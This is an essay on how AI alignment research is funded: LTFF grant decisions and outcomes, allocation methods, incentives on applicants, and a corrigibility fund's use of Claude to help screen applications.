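In 2019 a commenter on the EA Forum noticed that most of the LTFF's independent AI safety grantees had almost no online presence. Turner and David Manheim were the only exceptions the commenter knew of. The commenter would most have liked to fund people who wrote interesting things about AI safety on LessWrong, such as Wentworth and Hubinger, and asked whether such people were not applying or whether the managers preferred people they had met in person.

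Habryka, too, was most excited about people who took part in the online discussion, but he thought that mostly they weren't applying to the fund. Some of its grantees had come through Zhu's networking. Another commenter thought researchers who met at private retreats and workshops were better on average than those who posted online, and noted that most alignment researchers posted little or nothing.

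One researcher on the commenter's list replied that they had made one half-hearted application and had no references, because they didn't know many people in the field. They posted online because it was one of the few ways they could get good feedback. They were sceptical of anyone who did research for years without writing it up, since others couldn't build on it. Relying on references has a weakness here, because a researcher who works in the open but knows few people in the field may have nobody to vouch for them, even with plenty of work to show. The fund did respond to public work, though. Its next round included Wentworth's first grant, and by 2021 Hubinger was helping to choose the grantees.

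Habryka had already made public writing almost a condition of his support for Manheim, who worked on strategy and risk rather than alignment theory. In August 2019, Manheim got $30,000 for a project on international relations. The project didn't excite Habryka, but he trusted Manheim's sense of what to work on and told him to feel free to choose. He probably wouldn't have recommended the grant without Manheim's record of public discussion, and he would be "fairly hesitant" to support another if that discussion suddenly stopped. The fund could easily check whether Manheim was still writing publicly, even if it disagreed with him.

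In 2021 Manheim and collaborators received $80,000 to map the structure of risks from AI. Habryka found the proposal rather vague, but said he had seen no evidence against his earlier opinion of Manheim, a standard that is easy to meet when there is little evidence. Habryka's best guess was that the grant would give some promising people more time to think about AI risk.

Logan Strohl received another $80,000 in the same round, to develop a method for making progress on questions that are still too confusing for a theory. The method, which Strohl called "naturalism", relies on patient observation in areas where a person's existing concepts mislead them. Strohl had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Habryka had many positive references for Strohl, but thought the project would quite likely produce little of value.

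When a commenter asked how he would judge whether the grant had succeeded, Habryka was unusually specific. He would look at whether the people Strohl worked with seemed to benefit, and whether they later cited the programme as a major influence on their research habits and career choices. In the long run he hoped the ideas would spread through the field as Focusing had. Many alignment researchers had picked up that technique from psychotherapy. He also expected to try the material on his own research problems and perhaps get some colleagues to do the same. He gave no precise numbers or dates, and people who have spent months on a method tend to say it helped. But the project could fail by these standards, unlike many grants at the time, and Strohl knew some of what the fund hoped to see.

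People the fund turned down rarely explained in public what happened next. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) is an exception. It describes four years spent trying to become an alignment researcher from southern Japan. Paul Christiano paid for nine months of the work, much of it programming and experiments. Then the LTFF and another fund both refused to support him, and he gave up. He didn't blame the funders. He wrote that his results hadn't been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he hadn't built good relationships with people who could have persuaded the fund managers of his potential. Living far from the research hubs had made that harder. He also admitted to large gaps in his mathematics and machine learning, so the refusals may well have been right. But a much better researcher who was equally isolated would have had the same trouble finding a referee.

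### What became of 23 grants

Nuño Sempere's 2021 evaluation, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. For each grant, he did a brief search on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and judged how well the project had gone. He contacted few people, partly to save time and partly to see how much an outsider could find out. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

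| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

Eleven grants did at least as well as expected. That is 48% of all 23, but 65% of the 17 that Sempere had enough information to judge. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the eleven grants' share of the money (41%). He found that rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better, which supports Hubinger's emphasis on track records.

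We can't judge from the table how well the LTFF chose conceptual alignment researchers. The two rounds also funded other kinds of work, and the eleven successes include educational videos and a community centre in Moscow. Turner's first grant came from the April 2019 round, but Sempere kept nearly all the individual verdicts private to spare the grantees. "As expected" also depends on what one person thought was reasonable to expect, and a project can meet a modest expectation without doing much good.

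The six grants with very little information matter most for judging quiet researchers. Sempere was at first inclined to count missing information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several grantees seemed to have produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to recognise. The success rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six did as well as expected.

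## 2022–2026: More applicants and less time for each

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Asya Bergal, who had chaired the fund since February 2021, gave these figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) as she stepped down. She had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, and thought this had brought in good grants that other funders never saw. But the managers still worked part-time, generally three to ten hours a week.

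Even ten managers working five hours a week would have had about three hours for each application, less than a third of the time Gooen had thought a typical $20,000 project needed. Five managers had scored Wentworth's application in 2021, but by 2023 one manager evaluated most applications, with Bergal as a second reviewer. She wrote that the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

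The public explanations also shrank. In its report for *December 2021*, the fund said that it had more grants to describe and little time to do so. It listed another $50,000 for Wentworth, which it had recommended to a private donor, and referred readers to its earlier writing about him for the reasons. Bergal later stopped requiring payout reports and let some grantees stay private. She thought this was worth it because it led to more good grants, but it also made it harder for outsiders to learn why the fund had renewed a grant.

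Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, replied to Bergal that managers with so little time leaned heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. As a result, known applicants were much more likely to get money, and the fund tended to miss promising people outside its social circle. Kagan wanted the fund to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal had found that weaker evaluators took up more of her time, because she didn't know how far to trust their summaries and felt she had to read the whole application herself.

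A commenter, Joel Becker, suggested letting junior managers approve grants alone when the risk of harm was low. That would have saved time, but conceptual research grants usually fail because a year's work leads nowhere, which harms nobody. Junior managers would therefore have decided many of the applications that are hardest to judge. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and saved reading time by asking for full ones from only 101. It funded 60.

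The LTFF also had little time to evaluate past grants. After Sempere's check of its early grants, a critic complained on the EA Forum about later ones, including grants to independent researchers whose proposals had not led to published papers. Caleb Parikh, who by then led the fund, agreed that it should publish more retrospective evaluations and said it had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results. He also offered to compare the critic's list with the fund's internal progress reports, which might have shown progress that never became a paper.

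### Dividing too little money

In July 2023 Wentworth reported that alignment funders had gone, within a month or two, from lacking good people and projects to fund to running short of money. They had told him about the earlier lack for several years. His report was based on casual conversations, and his own grant came from the LTFF. Still, a commenter described a rejection email that supports his account. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme with $5 million to give, had received 600 applications asking for about $150 million.

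A funder that can grant only one dollar for every thirty requested has to compare good applications with each other. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* describes a method for doing this, adapted from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About five evaluators each estimated how much value a project would create at various funding levels, and an algorithm used these estimates to allocate the money.

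Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator has $60,000 to divide between researchers X and Y. The first $30,000 for X produces 5 units of value per $10,000, and the next $30,000 produces only 2 per $10,000. Money for Y produces 3 units per $10,000 throughout. The evaluator should give X the first $30,000 and Y the rest, for a total of 24 units. Giving everything to X would produce 21 units, and giving everything to Y would produce 18.

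When several evaluators want to fund the same researcher, they split the cost. If two evaluators each allocate $30,000 to a researcher, the researcher still gets $30,000, and each evaluator gets $15,000 back to spend on their next choice. This keeps donors from paying twice for the same thing or waiting for each other to go first. It also lets one evaluator fund a researcher whom the others don't understand, which is useful in conceptual research because it may be hard to find even two people who can follow an agenda.

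The method gives an evaluator no way to estimate the 5, the 2 and the 3. If X's second $30,000 were worth 4 units per $10,000 instead of 2, X would get the whole $60,000. When X asks for a renewal, the funder has to decide what another six months of X's thinking is worth before running the algorithm.

### Pretended vision

Applicants to both Lightspeed and the LTFF had to explain what impact their project would have on the world and how they would know whether they had achieved its goal. Elizabeth Van Nostrand (2023), in *Grant applications and grand narratives*, objected that this question seemed to call for a grand story about reducing existential risk. She usually applied for narrow projects, such as giving nutrition tests to vegans in effective altruism. The question made her want to make things up and claim far more certainty than she had. In the discussion that followed, she said the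 promise of money and status had pushed her to fake having a vision, which had probably slowed her down.

The problem is probably worse in agent foundations, which Van Nostrand wasn't writing about. Someone trying to define goal-directedness may not know whether the definition will ever help anyone build a safe AI system. A rival who confidently describes a path from definition to theorem to safe superintelligence will look better on the application form, even if the path is made up.

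Seth Herd proposed that funders say on the application form that applicants don't need a grand narrative, because the funder might have one that the project fits into. He argued that somebody still has to work out why the project would matter, but that the applicant and grantmaker can share that work. This is sensible, since a good grantmaker should know more than a new applicant about what the field needs. But it gives grantmakers more work, and those at the LTFF had perhaps three hours for each application.

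Funders also have a good reason to press for details, because a vague application from an honest researcher at an early stage can look the same as one from somebody with no ideas. Van Nostrand herself said that "do technical alignment research" was a stupid plan without specifics. A funder could ask a conceptual researcher what exactly is confusing, what they have already tried and what would make them give up on the approach, without asking them to predict the fate of the world.

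The complaint about incentives has continued. Dan Braun (2026) wrote that job and funding incentives work against ambitious research, and wanted to honour people who had taken risks on directions that didn't work out. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that his view depended on which directions Braun meant. He was glad that some ambitious theoretical work had happened. But he thought ambition had probably made research on the inner workings of AI models substantially worse, and wished the people doing it had been more careful in their claims about progress. Funders who simply reward ambition would therefore also reward people who exaggerate.

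### Claude as second reader

In 2026 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, became the unpaid manager of the new Corrigibility Research Fund. A corrigible AI system helps the people in charge of it stay in charge and correct it. If it noticed that its designers had given it a mistaken goal, it would tell them and let them fix it. Harms stresses that corrigibility is about what the system wants, and involves more than obeying orders or shutting down when asked.

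The fund accepts everything from pure theory to experiments, but Harms wanted work that was legible and relevant to people who make decisions about real AI systems. He warned that he was unlikely to fund theory too esoteric to interest someone like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, or ideas incompatible with machine learning. Some agent foundations research would probably not meet these criteria. But he considered philosophical work and mathematical formalisation among the most promising directions, and was surprised that almost nobody proposed them. Many applicants wanted to test whether current models misbehave, which he considered easy and not very interesting.

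Harms received over 100 applications, and the Corrigibility Research Fund published a detailed account of how he chose among them. He thought that knowing who an applicant was often helped him more than reading the application. But he worried that this favoured people who were already known, so his ideal applicant was a relative outsider who had shown an interest in corrigibility before the fund existed. He also preferred small requests and cared more about drawing people into alignment research permanently than about the particular project. He planned to reject most middling applications because he expected a few outstanding grants to produce most of the benefit.

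He first read every application himself and judged about 75% not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. He then gave 93 of them to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, using a separate instance for each and including a draft of his criteria. He asked Claude to give its own verdict, research the applicant's background and point out red flags.

Harms and Claude gave exactly the same verdict in 73% of cases. In another 6% they differed only over whether an application was promising or very promising. In about a fifth of cases one of them saw promise and the other didn't. Harms then reread the application and Claude's reasons. If he thought Claude had missed something, he added to the written criteria and ran a more powerful model to see whether the verdict changed. The disagreements ended as follows, as shares of all the applications that Claude read:

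| First verdicts | Harms adopted Claude's view | Claude changed to Harms's view | Harms overrode Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harms saw promise, Claude didn't | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude saw promise, Harms didn't | 4% | 3% | 2% |

Harms points out that labelling every application "Not Promising" would have matched his verdicts about 75% of the time, more often than Claude's 73%. But it would also have missed every application he liked. His rounded figures suggest that out of every 100 applications, he liked about 25, and Claude liked about 14 of those plus 9 that he had dismissed. Harms therefore liked about 60% of the applications Claude liked, compared with 25% of all applications, so Claude's verdicts clearly tracked his to some extent.

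This was partly because Claude was applying his own criteria. The exported emails also contained his replies to applicants, which sometimes hinted at what he thought of them. So their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two human experts who have read the work separately, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers did in 2016.

The disagreements were more useful. In about 13% of cases, Claude changed the mind of Harms, an expert who had already read the application. It usually persuaded him against an application he had liked, but about four applicants got a second chance. The exercise took him about 13 hours, or some eight minutes per application, and he did other work during much of that time. Nobody can yet say whether the changed verdicts were better, because that depends on what the applicants went on to do, and the fund turned most of them away.

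Claude also gave applicants credit for the wrong things. It sometimes downloaded an applicant's code and counted it in their favor that the code passed as many tests as they had said. Harms was worried about people who hid a superficial understanding of his ideas, not people who lied about test results. Twice he tried and failed to make Claude less charitable. Both applicants were established academics who cited his work in ways that he found shallow and Claude judged genuine. Harms was also convinced that AI had written much of their text.

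### Signals that anyone can copy

Harms counted obvious AI writing against an applicant. He acknowledged innocent explanations, such as poor English or being too busy with research, but thought it more often meant that the person lacked motivation or skill, or had told an AI agent to find money. He regretted that this rule could hurt brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a compelling application, but saw no way to avoid it. He did not object to AI use if the result read like the work of a human expert.

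AI writing makes a thoughtful application weaker evidence that the applicant is serious, even when nobody can detect the AI's use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of applicants are serious, and that without AI, 60% of the serious applicants and 10% of the others can write a thoughtful page about corrigibility. An applicant who sends such a page then has a 67% chance of being serious. If AI raises those shares to 80% and 50%, the average page improves, but the chance falls to 35%.

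Published criteria have a similar effect, because applicants can write what the funder has said he wants to read. Harms knew this but published his criteria anyway, for transparency and because he thought others in the field would benefit. Publishing them made him suspicious of references to his own writing, especially from people who didn't seem to read the forums where it appears. An applicant who has studied his work must therefore show more than familiarity with it, for example by pointing out a question it doesn't answer.

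Some of Harms's other evidence is harder to fake, such as an interest in corrigibility that began before the applicant read his criteria. He also held video calls with the few finalists he was least sure about, and he watched how people responded to criticism. Several of the eventual grantees had sent early proposals that he more or less rejected, and came back with much better ones. Responding well to criticism is a good test for conceptual research, since much of the work is noticing why an idea fails and improving it. But judging this takes an expert's time, which the LTFF had run out of.

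The Corrigibility Research Fund made eight grants totalling $132,000, out of about $2.5 million requested. The largest, $35,000, went to Ian Kahn, who had no substantial public work on corrigibility but had discussed it with Harms since March. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu got $20,000 to spend eight weeks trying to formalise corrigibility. Harms wasn't sure they could make progress, but their enthusiasm impressed him, and Liu had become absorbed in the problem after Harms criticised their first proposal.

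The grant to Ben Saudek, a mathematics and philosophy undergraduate, came closest to a renewal. Saudek had spent the summer writing purely theoretical essays about corrigibility, which Harms said had improved his own understanding. Saudek then asked for $3,000 to train a language model to be corrigible. Harms was surprised, and hoped the project wouldn't distract Saudek from theory. He paid for it largely because he expected the money to keep Saudek thinking about corrigibility.

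These grants backed people and plans, though in a few cases Harms had earlier work to go on. The round did not review what grantees had done with a year's money, and a second reader who helps screen proposals may be much less useful for judging a new definition. Harms planned to reward finished work separately, with prizes of $40,000 at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December. Van Nostrand had also favoured paying for work once it was done, because researchers would not have to promise anything. But many independent researchers, unlike her, can't afford to wait for the money.

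### After the LTFF

In *Closing the LTFF*, which explained the decision to close the fund in 2026, Parikh disagreed that the field mainly needed more hours of evaluation. He argued that it was more important to notice considerations that others underrate, and that full-time grantmakers were badly placed to develop such deep views. The LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded, and those people now preferred to do other things.

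Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has chosen a full-time team, which is closer to what Kagan had recommended. EA Funds has promised quick, reliable answers and quarterly public reports that explain representative grants. The first report is due before the end of 2026. A full-time manager will have more time for each application but will still depend on referees to judge a mathematical agenda.

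The LTFF's managers are directing up to three-quarters of its remaining money themselves, mainly through Habryka's platform, *Lightcone Commons*. The Corrigibility Research Fund has also moved its applications there. Applicants have to describe their work, their plans for the money, the people involved and some logistics, but they don't have to include a section on their impact on the world. The evaluators include Van Nostrand, Habryka, Parikh, Soares and Yudkowsky. The platform's first round of grants had been decided by November 2026.

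Donors on the platform can choose projects themselves, for which Habryka recommends setting aside about 50 hours, or spend about 10 hours deciding which evaluators to trust. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, or $20,000 on a $1 million grant and $400 on a $20,000 stipend for an independent researcher. An evaluator who spent ten hours on that stipend would earn $40 an hour if the researcher received it and nothing otherwise.
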